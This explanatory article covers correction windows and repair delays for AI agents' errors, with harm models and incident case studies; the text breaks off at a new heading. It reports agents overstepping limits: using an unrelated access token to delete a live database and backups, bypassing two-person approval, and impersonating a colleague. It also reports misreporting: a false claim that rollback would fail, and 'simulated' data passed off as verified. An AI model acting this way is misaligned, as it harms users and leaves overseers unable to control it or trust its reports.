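# Correction windows and the harm done before an AI agent's error is fixed

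## What is a correction window?

A correction window is the period after an action during which a given kind of correction is still possible. For example, a shop may accept returns for thirty days, and an email program may let users unsend a message for a few seconds. These windows matter for AI agents because agents change bookings, files and accounts on someone's behalf, and that person often learns of a mistake only after it has taken effect.

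A traveller with hotel rooms booked in Lyon and Turin drops Lyon from the trip and asks an agent to cancel the hotel there. The agent cancels the Turin hotel instead. Ten minutes later, the Turin hotel still has the room and can reinstate the booking. Once it has sold the room to somebody else, it can offer only another room or money. After the trip, it can offer only money. The agent's mistake is the same in each case, but the available remedy depends on what has happened by the time somebody tries to correct it.

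### Agents and errors

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines agents by their tools, which let a system run code, call outside services or message other agents.

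If a chatbot recommends the wrong hotel, the traveller can ignore the recommendation, but an agent goes ahead and books the room. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of publicly documented incidents, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that people can correct or retract a wrong answer, whereas an action may have removed what is needed to reverse it.

An error here is an action that departs from what the person wanted, regardless of what the software reports. The Turin cancellation was an error even though the hotel's system accepted it and sent a confirmation. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent instead bought a dozen, successfully charging about $31 to the journalist's card. Sometimes the error arises inside the service that the agent uses. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents a commercial people-search service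 that received a badly formatted range for company size, ignored it, and returned 160,884 records with the usual success code. Most of those records concerned companies outside the range.

An action's technical success doesn't determine whether anyone can repair the result. A deletion that works perfectly, for example, may be harder to repair than one that fails halfway. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates agents' actions by how far people can undo them, assuming that each action succeeds exactly as requested.

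Some researchers use "error" more broadly. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, which includes a misread instruction or an unsupported assumption that has not yet changed anything outside the agent. This broader definition is useful for studying where mistakes come from. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines, the first thing to go wrong was almost always a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a page showed. The hotel agent, too, may have mixed up its two bookings several steps before it sent the cancellation. If it had caught the mix-up before then, there would have been nothing to repair, so the correction window starts at the mistaken action rather than at the confusion that led to it.

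### From the action to the repair

Suppose the agent sends the cancellation at 2:00. The hotel's confirmation arrives a minute later, and the traveller reads it at 2:06. By then the agent has also started to cancel the train to Turin, since the trip there now looks pointless. The traveller stops the agent at 2:07 and calls the hotel, which reinstates the booking at 2:10.

The whole ten minutes are the correction delay, the time from an agent's mistaken action until its effects have been corrected. It has three parts:

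- The detection delay is the part that passes before anyone notices the error, here six minutes.
- The stop delay runs from noticing the error until the agent no longer adds to it, here one minute.
- The repair delay runs from stopping the agent until the effects already produced have been put right, here three minutes.

An action can take effect some time after an agent decides on it. For example, an agent may schedule a payment for Friday, and until then, correcting a mistake only requires cancelling the instruction. Designers can create this kind of delay with a hold, a deliberate pause between an agent's decision and the moment its action takes effect.

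Detection time depends heavily on what the error looks like. The experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) gave agents faulty results from their tools. The agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. People miss quiet errors too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) has a category for conversations in which the system got something wrong and the user didn't notice, and may even have thanked it. The traveller could easily miss the error in the same way, because the hotel's email is a cancellation notice and the traveller expects one that afternoon. The detection delay therefore ends when somebody notices the error, which may be long after the evidence appeared. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* likewise separately counts the runs in which contradicting evidence appeared, those in which an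 agent acted on it, and those in which the response removed the fault.

Stopping takes no time if the agent did one thing and finished, but it can take much longer when work is still under way. Reid and colleagues describe systems in which a supervising agent launches other agents and gives them tasks. If someone shuts down only the supervisor, the others may keep running unseen. They also warn that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent and roll back its actions, since otherwise they can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene. In one case that Wang and colleagues report, an Australian telecommunications firm's agent kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Halting the agent did not bring back the technicians already on the road, so recalling them was a matter for repair.

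An agent may notice and repair its own error. Duan and colleagues describe one that was searching for flights and, at its third step, selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed the airport code there at the fourth step, recognised the problem at the fifth, and reopened the airline's site at the eighth to resume the search. Sometimes there is no identifiable moment of detection. In another of their examples, an agent could switch back and forth between two product pages, despite already knowing which product met the requirements, and then pick the right one.

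### How the delay differs from the window

The correction window is the period after a mistaken action during which the mistake can still be corrected. It depends on different things from the correction delay, which is the time from the action until the mistake is corrected. In the hotel case, the delay depends on how often the traveller reads email and how quickly the hotel answers the telephone. The window for getting the same room back depends on demand for rooms in Turin, and the traveller cannot know when it will close.

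One error can have several windows, because each kind of correction has its own. The original room is available until the hotel resells it, and a different room there is available until the hotel fills up or the trip is over. A refund may be available for months. Asking whether an error is "still correctable" is therefore too vague to be of much use, because a traveller who can get the room is in a very different position from one who can only get a refund.

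The error must be repaired, not just noticed, before the window closes. If another guest had taken the room at 2:08, the traveller who read the email at 2:06 would still have lost it. Wang and colleagues distinguish the points at which correction can fail: nobody notices the error, somebody notices it but has no chance to act, an attempt to stop the agent fails, or nobody can undo the result. They observe that an agent works through a series of operations, which in principle gives people a chance to intervene. In the incidents they class as lacking timely intervention, that chance had passed before anyone could use it.

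The distinction also shows when a faster response would help. If the hotel resells the room after five hours, a traveller who responds after four hours instead of six saves the booking. Responding after two days instead of three does nothing for the original room, although it may leave more time to find another. A long delay can also increase the harm while the window is still open. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website at any time, but every sale made before the correction adds to the loss.

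Some windows close on a fixed date, as when a storage provider keeps deleted files for a set number of days. Others close when a third party acts, as when another guest takes the room. An agent can also close a window itself by deleting the copies from which restoration would normally start. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with every backup stored at the same level, in roughly nine seconds.

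### Restoration, compensation and residual harm

Restoration means returning the affected thing to the state it would have been in without the error, which is not always the state it was in before. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of a private file that an agent has wrongly edited. Restoring a saved copy may bring the old text back, but it also wipes out any work a colleague has done on the file since, which would still be there if the error hadn't happened.

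They set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The party on whose authority the agent acts must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's intervention. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Even the ten-minute hotel repair fails this standard, because the hotel has received the cancellation and may have to agree to reverse it. The hotel does restore the booking in the ordinary sense if the room, dates and price are the same. The strict conditions are still informative, since a repair that needs another party's cooperation can go no faster than that party does. The condition about outsiders is the hardest to meet once information has got out, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it.

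Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without removing it, such as a refund, an apology or a room on a different floor. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to operate ordinary applications and recover from mistakes, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after an erroneous notification. The recipients have still read the first message, but the second may keep them from acting on it. The paper's proposed undo screen marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically, so that users do not mistake a partial repair for a complete one.

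Residual harm is what remains after all possible restoration and compensation. If the hotel reinstates the booking after ten minutes, the residual harm is a phone call and some worry. If the hotel has already resold the room, the traveller may end up with a worse one. After the trip, the hotel can repay the extra cost of a last-minute room elsewhere, but it cannot give back the evening spent looking for it. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the existence of a refund does not show that it covers all the consequences, and that an action can do serious harm before any compensation arrives. For example, a traveller may have nowhere to sleep that night even though a refund is guaranteed.

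The harm may also fall on someone else. Once a second guest has taken the Turin room, the hotel could restore the first booking only by turning that guest away. Wang and colleagues describe a similar real case. While trying out what it could do in a booking system, an agent removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user, so nothing offered to the user would have made up for the loss.

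An action is irreversible when no available step can remove its important effects or adequately make up for them. This depends partly on circumstances, since the same deletion may be trivial with a good backup and permanent without one.

### Why agents make the question pressing

Human assistants also make errors such as cancelling the wrong hotel, but agents work so fast that their errors are harder to catch in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Having the agent ask permission at each step may not solve this, because people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Checking only the finished output also misses errors. Reid and colleagues call the general condition "oversight saturation" and note that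 it can begin well before any particular failure goes unnoticed. In the PocketOS case, even a careful review afterwards would have come too late, because a person would have had to intervene within nine seconds.

Agents can work for long stretches between human checks. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Some newer agents, such as those in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), start when an event or timer triggers them rather than when a person does. They act without direct supervision and carry information from one session to the next. If such an agent makes a mistake overnight that raises no alert, the detection delay may last at least until somebody looks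 in the morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that agents' failures can cause greater harm because humans have fewer chances to intervene.

However, less frequent approval does not have to mean less oversight. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval more often than newcomers did, but also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a shift towards active monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is plausible when errors show early and can still be repaired, but monitoring is a weak safeguard for an action whose correction window closes before the person watching can react.

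Agents' ability to correct themselves has a similar limit. Duan and colleagues found that agents often recovered from errors within a few steps and without help, so stepping in at once can interrupt a recovery. Their evidence comes from web browsing, document editing and similar computer tasks, where going back and trying again is often enough. An agent that has cancelled the wrong hotel room may notice immediately, but it still needs the hotel to restore the booking.

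## How does harm grow while an error stands?

The cost of a delay depends on how an error does its harm. Some errors do all their damage at once, while others keep adding to it until somebody steps in. The simple model below separates these cases. It combines standard parts and is not itself a published result. If d is the correction delay, the total harm H is

H(d) = A + ∫₀ᵈ r(t) dt + J(d) + S(d)

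- A is the immediate harm, which the action does as soon as it takes effect.
- r(t) is the rate at which further harm arises at time t. The integral adds it up from the action to the correction, so a constant rate gives simply r × d.
- J(d) is the sum of the jumps in harm from deadlines that pass before the correction.
- S(d) is the harm that spreads through other people or systems when they copy the error or rely on it.

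A real error often has several of these parts, but each has its own shape on a graph of harm against delay.

### Four shapes of harm

When an error does all its harm immediately, the harm does not grow while the error stands. For example, if an agent sends a surprise party invitation to the guest of honour, who reads it straight away, the surprise is spoiled whether somebody notices the mistake a minute or a week later.

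Few real errors are this pure. An AI agent deleted the PocketOS database in seconds, but the deletion also caused a 30-hour outage at the company, which makes software for car rental firms, according to *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, from the news site Computing. The data was eventually recovered, The Verge reported in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The deletion did immediate harm, and the outage continued to do harm until the repair was finished.

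When an error does harm at a steady rate, the total harm grows in proportion to how long the error stands. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), from the technology site InfoQ, describes an agent with full access to its operator's Amazon cloud account. Its task was to scan a hobbyists' computer network, a job that needed only a $5-a-month server by community estimates. The agent rented five very large machines and then repeatedly duplicated the whole setup. The operator noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30, a sum Amazon later reduced to $1,894. The original bill averages roughly $270 per hour of delay, although the true rate must have risen as the agent added machines.

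*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial company that repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted entry. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, which cost about $50,000. An hour's delay there cost nearly 200 times as much as in the network-scanning case.

Threshold harm stays flat over time and then jumps. If an agent attaches the wrong budget to a grant application, the error does no harm as long as the applicant replaces the file before Friday's deadline. If the applicant replaces it an hour late, they may lose the grant for the year. Once the grant is lost, further delay adds little harm.

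Harm that spreads grows slowly at first, then faster, and levels off when few people or systems are left to reach. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent from the app-building company Lovable. The agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out. Nobody noticed, and the faulty check went into more than 170 apps, which would have stayed faulty even if the agent had then been corrected.

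*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a false claim among cooperating AI agents much like an infection. Agents can pick up the claim from other agents whose output they use, and a recovery rate represents everything that counters the claim, including self-correction and outside checks. The claim spreads if agents adopt it faster than they drop it.

To compare the value of correcting errors sooner, suppose four errors each do $1,600 of harm if they stand for eight hours. The steady error does $200 of harm an hour, the threshold error has a deadline at six hours, and the harm from the spreading error doubles every hour.

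| Shape | Corrected after 8 hours | After 7 hours | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Steady | $1,600 | $1,400 | $800 |
| Threshold | $1,600 | $1,600 | $0 |
| Spreading | $1,600 | $800 | $100 |

Correcting the error one hour sooner saves nothing if the harm is immediate, $200 if it is steady and $800 if it is spreading. If the harm has a threshold, correcting the error an hour sooner prevents all of the harm when the deadline falls within that hour and none of it otherwise.

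A quick correction limits the spread of an error only if it arrives while the error is still spreading. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, a study of the social network X, where volunteers write corrections called community notes. A note appears under a post once enough raters whose past ratings differ find it helpful. The study covers 237,677 posts, which users shared more than 431 million times. Among posts that eventually carried a note, half of the reposts made in the first 36 hours came within 6.25 hours on average, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear.

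The researchers compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. A note cut later reposts by 62% on average. Notes that appeared when a post was four to eight hours old cut them by 68%, but those that appeared at 20 to 24 hours cut them by only 46%. A late note therefore has fewer reposts left to prevent and prevents a smaller share of them. The smaller share may be partly due to the posts themselves, since those that attract an early note may be different in kind. Even at the 68% rate, a note that appears after half the reposts have happened prevents only about a third of the total.

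Detecting such errors sooner would help only partly, because rating a correction also takes hours. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health-related posts and found a median of 10.4 hours before somebody wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Even if somebody wrote a note as soon as a misleading post appeared, rating would typically take longer than the 6.25 hours in which half the reposts occur. These figures come from people's posts, but an agent's false statement on the same network would have to wait for the same raters.

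### A billing error, hour by hour

Suppose a subscription company's billing agent starts charging customers who have already paid. It wrongly charges 200 accounts an hour, $30 each. Staff notice after six hours and need another half hour to stop it. By then the agent has charged 6.5 × 200 = 1,300 accounts, and the customers have lost 1,300 × $30 = $39,000.

The company can refund all of that money, but two other costs remain. Handling each refund costs $8, or $10,400 for the 1,300 accounts. Each day until the refunds arrive, 1% of the affected accounts (13) also become overdrawn and incur a $35 bank fee, which adds $455 a day. The residual harm is $10,400 + $455 = $10,855 if the refunds take one day, and $10,400 + $2,275 = $12,675 if they take five.

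Noticing the error after one hour instead of six would limit it to 300 accounts, and both costs would shrink accordingly:

| | Refunds after one day | Refunds after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice after six hours | $10,855 | $12,675 |
| Staff notice after one hour | $2,505 | $2,925 |

Detecting the error five hours sooner saves more than $8,000, while issuing refunds four days sooner saves at most $1,820. Each additional affected account adds $8 in handling costs, which faster refunds can't remove. The result would be different if handling were cheap and overdraft fees were common, so a company would need its own figures before deciding where to focus its effort.

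The company pays for the handling, while the customers pay the bank fees. Handling costs $10,400 whether the company sends the refunds in one day or five, so if it counts only its own costs, it has no financial reason to hurry. If it also reimburses the fees, the customers get that money back and the company has a financial reason to send the refunds sooner.

For any one customer, the overdraft fee is threshold harm, because nothing happens until the balance falls below zero. But 1,300 customers have different balances and bills, so their fees come on different days, and the company can see a nearly steady daily total.

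### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, long before current AI agents, the harm from a trading failure at Knight Capital also grew as rate multiplied by delay, on a much larger scale. Knight was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

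Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, so the old function would no longer stop once a customer's order was filled.

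When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. Exchanges have rules for cancelling some erroneous trades, but Knight's remaining positions cost it more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

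Knight's loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Unwanted shares built up throughout that time, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of them. The rate was not constant, because staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the error worse.

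Knight had a chance to correct the fault before it cost anything. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error with the old function. Nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Detection was fairly quick once trading began, as senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building in one of the firm's accounts. But that account held positions from several sources, so they could not readily tell where this one came from, and Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. The router kept trading while they looked for the cause, so much of the 45 minutes was stop delay. A faster alarm would have helped only if somebody had been ready to disconnect the router before understanding the fault.

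The error also affected other traders, and Knight's own loss doesn't include those effects. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC notes that some market participants got worse prices as a result and others got better ones.

### Why the average delay misleads

Average delay is a sufficient measure of a correction process only when harm grows steadily. In the billing example, the total time customers go without their money grows with the square of the delay, because a longer delay means both more customers and a longer wait for each. If the agent keeps making wrong charges for d hours and the company then refunds everyone, 200d customers have waited an average of d/2 hours, for a total of 200d × d/2 = 100d² hours.

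Two companies each have two such errors. The first corrects both after five hours. The second corrects one after one hour and the other after nine. Both average five hours, but the average squared delay is 25 for the first and (1 + 81)/2 = 41 for the second, so the second company's errors do 64% more harm. The difference of 16 is the variance of the second company's delays, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. When harm grows with the square of the delay, average harm is proportional to the variance plus the square of the average delay. A company can therefore reduce harm by making its slowest corrections faster, even if its average delay stays the same.

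When there is a deadline, uneven correction times can help or hurt. With an eight-hour deadline, the company that takes five hours each time meets it twice, while the uneven company misses it once. With a four-hour deadline, the steady company misses it both times, while the uneven company meets it once. The outcome depends on the share of corrections that arrive in time, which can't be determined from the average alone.

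The average delay can also overstate the harm when some corrections are very slow. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on X took 61.4 hours to appear on average, more than three times the median of 18.1. Some notes arrived days late, after most of the reposting was over. Cutting their delay from five days to four would lower the average but prevent few reposts. Cutting a note's delay from six hours to three could prevent many more, though it would lower the average much less.

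### When monitoring comes too late

If an error takes D minutes to detect and S minutes to stop, monitoring after the fact cannot prevent a harmful effect that follows e minutes after the action when e < D + S. It may still help people repair the effect or prevent later ones. In the billing example, staff could not have prevented any of the first 1,300 charges, but they prevented the 200 that would have followed in the next hour.

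*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale AI risks, similarly describes a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene. Stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave earlier consequences in place. These steps can overlap, though, and an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. Some safeguards block a dangerous action without needing to detect a problem.

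Knight's main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened and relied on a person to watch the screen. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic check on outgoing orders could have enforced the limit, but a person watching the screen could not have reacted in time.

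Sometimes the information arrives too late. InfoQ reports that Amazon's cloud billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so a spending alert based on it may go off only after the money has been spent. The record of an agent starting a large machine appears within minutes, so an operator who watched for that event could have stopped the network-scanning agent on the same day. Barring the agent from renting large machines would have limited the cost even without monitoring.

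A hold makes e longer, but it helps only if somebody can see the error during the pause. Suppose the billing company holds every charge for seven hours, slightly longer than its staff needed to notice and stop the error. If they check the pending charges, they can cancel all the wrong ones, but if they rely on customers' complaints, the hold does not help, because customers will not complain until the charges go through.

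## How long do agents' errors stand before someone corrects them?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how long AI agents' errors typically stand before someone corrects them. Public incidents, logs of failed test runs, and usage data from coding agents suggest that people who watch a coding agent work correct many visible errors within minutes. In the serious incidents on record, repair sometimes took hours or days, and some losses were permanent.

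### What the incident databases record

Two public databases, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, collect reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. Wang and colleagues searched the databases' 3,754 records for cases that seemed to involve agents, checked each one against the linked news reports, and kept 695. Two of the researchers classified what had gone wrong and how much the system had done on its own. A person took part at every step in low-autonomy incidents, while in high-autonomy incidents the agent took the lead and people delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

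Four of the twelve categories concern correction, and one incident can belong to several of them:

| What failed | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
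| The people affected could not undo the result or get an adequate remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

These counts do not show how often agents' errors go uncorrected. Calculating that rate would require the total number of errors, including those that users fixed without reporting them. The databases favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in the English-language press. They miss many of the shortest delays, because errors that users reverse within minutes rarely make the news, and they miss delays that are still running because nobody has noticed the error. Even the 152 "undetected" errors were eventually noticed, since they were reported.

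The search also missed some relevant cases. When the researchers checked a random sample of 280 records they had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the two databases would contain more than 200 further incidents.

Autonomy could plausibly take away people's chance to intervene, because an autonomous agent can finish a series of actions before it returns control to anyone. The second row is consistent with this, since 54 of the 60 incidents involved high autonomy, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the difference. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. Many of the 453 low-autonomy incidents also involve chatbots that only produced text, so there was no series of actions to interrupt.

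Neither database records how many actions an agent took between the last human input and the harm, or whether anybody could undo the outcome. Actual durations have to come from individual cases.

### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, two days to recover

The deletion of the PocketOS database is unusually well documented. The company's founder, Crane, described the first 30 hours in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Leib (2026) reported the recovery for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

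The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent's later explanation was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Events then went as follows:

- On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, 2026, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.
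- Within ten minutes, Crane had noticed and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive on X.
- On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS got its service running again from a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.
- On Sunday, Crane reported that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and that the company had restored the data within 30 minutes.

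Press reports say the outage lasted 30 hours, but that figure counts only the time up to Crane's post, and full recovery came later. The detection delay was at most ten minutes. There was no stop delay, because a single command had done all the damage. Almost all of the correction delay was repair delay, although the restoration itself took only half an hour.

Railway had a usable copy of the data all along. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps separate backups in another location for disasters such as a data centre failure. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The error could still be corrected on Saturday, but Crane could not tell, and PocketOS's customers spent the day doing emergency work by hand.

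The deletion would have been easier to correct if the agent had made it through Railway's website, which allowed 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead sent its command directly to Railway's API, where deletion took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the API.

Railway reports that PocketOS got all its data back. The remaining harm was mainly the time that Crane and customers lost before the recovery on Sunday. Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

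A user can also wrongly conclude that data is gone because an agent says so. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze, when its user, Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually. A user who believed the agent might have given up while the data was still recoverable.

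However, some errors cause real losses. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in Google's Antigravity coding tool that deleted the contents of an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

### An inbox, an outage and a security flaw

A faster way to stop the agent would not have helped in the PocketOS case, but it would have prevented most of the harm to a director at Meta. The director saw an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw begin deleting large numbers of the director's emails. Repeated stop commands from a phone had no effect, so the director had to get to a computer and end the program there. By then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

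The loss kept growing until the agent was stopped, and that delay depended on how far away the computer was. Seeing an error immediately is of limited use if the control that works is somewhere else. Wang and colleagues found that users who regained control generally did so by a different route from the one they used to instruct the system. Some needed a second device or an administrator. In Germany, an Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. The owner could not stop it by phone, and the music ended only when police entered the apartment and unplugged the speaker.

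In December 2025, an engineer assigned Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete the environment and create it again, which took an Amazon Web Services cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An outage is hard to miss, so most of that time was probably spent on repairs.

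This was at least the second such disruption within a few months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. Restoring a service does not fix the weakness that let the agent take it down. If the two disruptions had a common cause, it went uncorrected for much longer than either outage lasted.

The faulty access check from Lovable's agent was much harder to notice. No test caught it before the more than 170 affected applications went online, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A corrected check would keep out unauthorized visitors in the future, but it could not retrieve records that somebody had already copied.

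An error may last for weeks when it consists of many small decisions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give things away. It eventually set prices to zero, and at one point it bought a live fish. The business went broke. How far the agent had moved from its goal of making a profit was clear only from the accumulated results, not from any single conversation.

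These cases are too few and too unusual to yield an average, but they show that the longest part of the delay varies. Repair took longest in the PocketOS case, stopping the agent took longest in the inbox case, and recognising that a series of small concessions had become a failure took longest in the vending business case.

### How errors survive inside an agent's work

An agent may notice its own mistake even when no person is watching. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study from Villanova University, examines how often agents fail to do so. It covers 95 failed runs from two public collections, in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote software. The researchers had Claude read each run in full and record where the fault began, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

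Half of the faults had entered within the first 18% of the run. In the larger of the two collections, a fault then typically persisted for another two-thirds of the run before it showed in the final output. Before the failure, agents in 68 of the 95 runs (72%) had received or produced evidence that contradicted the error. They acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent that was supposed to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The researchers count 88% of these 68 runs as cases in which no agent acted on the evidence.

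An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and the agents responded in some way in 34, but none of the responses completely removed the faulty state. Four removed part of it. An agent stuck in a loop typically made a new plan but kept the mistaken belief behind the old one, so it soon began to repeat itself again.

The paper gives an example of this from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent never changed the account name back.

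Because the study includes only failed runs, its finding that no response fully worked is less damning than it sounds. If agents had completely corrected the fault that mattered, the run would usually have succeeded and been excluded. Agents still repaired some errors in these runs. In 11 of them, human reviewers had blamed an earlier step than Claude did, mostly because the agents had made a real error there and later fixed it. The study is compatible with the finding by Duan and colleagues that agents often recover within a few steps, but the proportion of all errors that go uncorrected remains unknown.

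The classifications also still need a human check. The researchers compared the step where Claude said the fault began with existing human labels for 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of them. Some disagreement is expected because the human reviewers were looking for the decisive mistake and Claude for the earliest one.

All the tasks ran in sandboxes, isolated environments where mistakes do little outside harm. In 92 runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system. The study can therefore show how long a false belief lasts as a share of an agent's work, but not how many hours a customer waits for a refund. Its most useful result for shortening real delays is that evidence of the fault was often available early, and in 32 runs it was already there when the fault entered. Claude judged that an independent checker reading the evidence the agents had ignored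 could have caught the fault in 70 of the 95 runs, but nobody has tested this by repeating the runs with such a checker.

### How long coding agents run before a person steps in

Usage data rarely show when an error began, but they show how long an agent works before its user gets a chance to respond. The usual measure is the length of a turn, which runs from the user's prompt until the agent stops.

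Two other studies can be compared with Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from the first week of June 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code.

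| Source | Agent | Median turn | Long turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | about 45 seconds | 1 in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code | about 20 seconds | 1 in 1,000 lasted 55 minutes or more |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | 63 seconds | 1 in 10 lasted over 6.5 minutes |

The table compares three different groups of users, so it does not show a trend over time. Most turns are short, which limits how long a typical error can stand before the user could notice it, but the user still has to look. Liu and colleagues found that minutes usually passed between the end of one Copilot turn and the start of the next. Users may spend some of that time reading the result and some on other work.

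An agent can take many actions in a short turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. If the second of ten actions is wrong, the agent may take eight more that depend on it before the user sees anything. In the Copilot data, the tools that edit files typically finished in 0.25 to 0.6 seconds, so even a user who was watching closely could interrupt only in time to prevent later edits.

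Tasks are also getting larger. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of its coding agent, Codex, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. An agent may finish such a task much faster, so the figure does not show how long anyone left the agent alone.

### When users correct a coding agent

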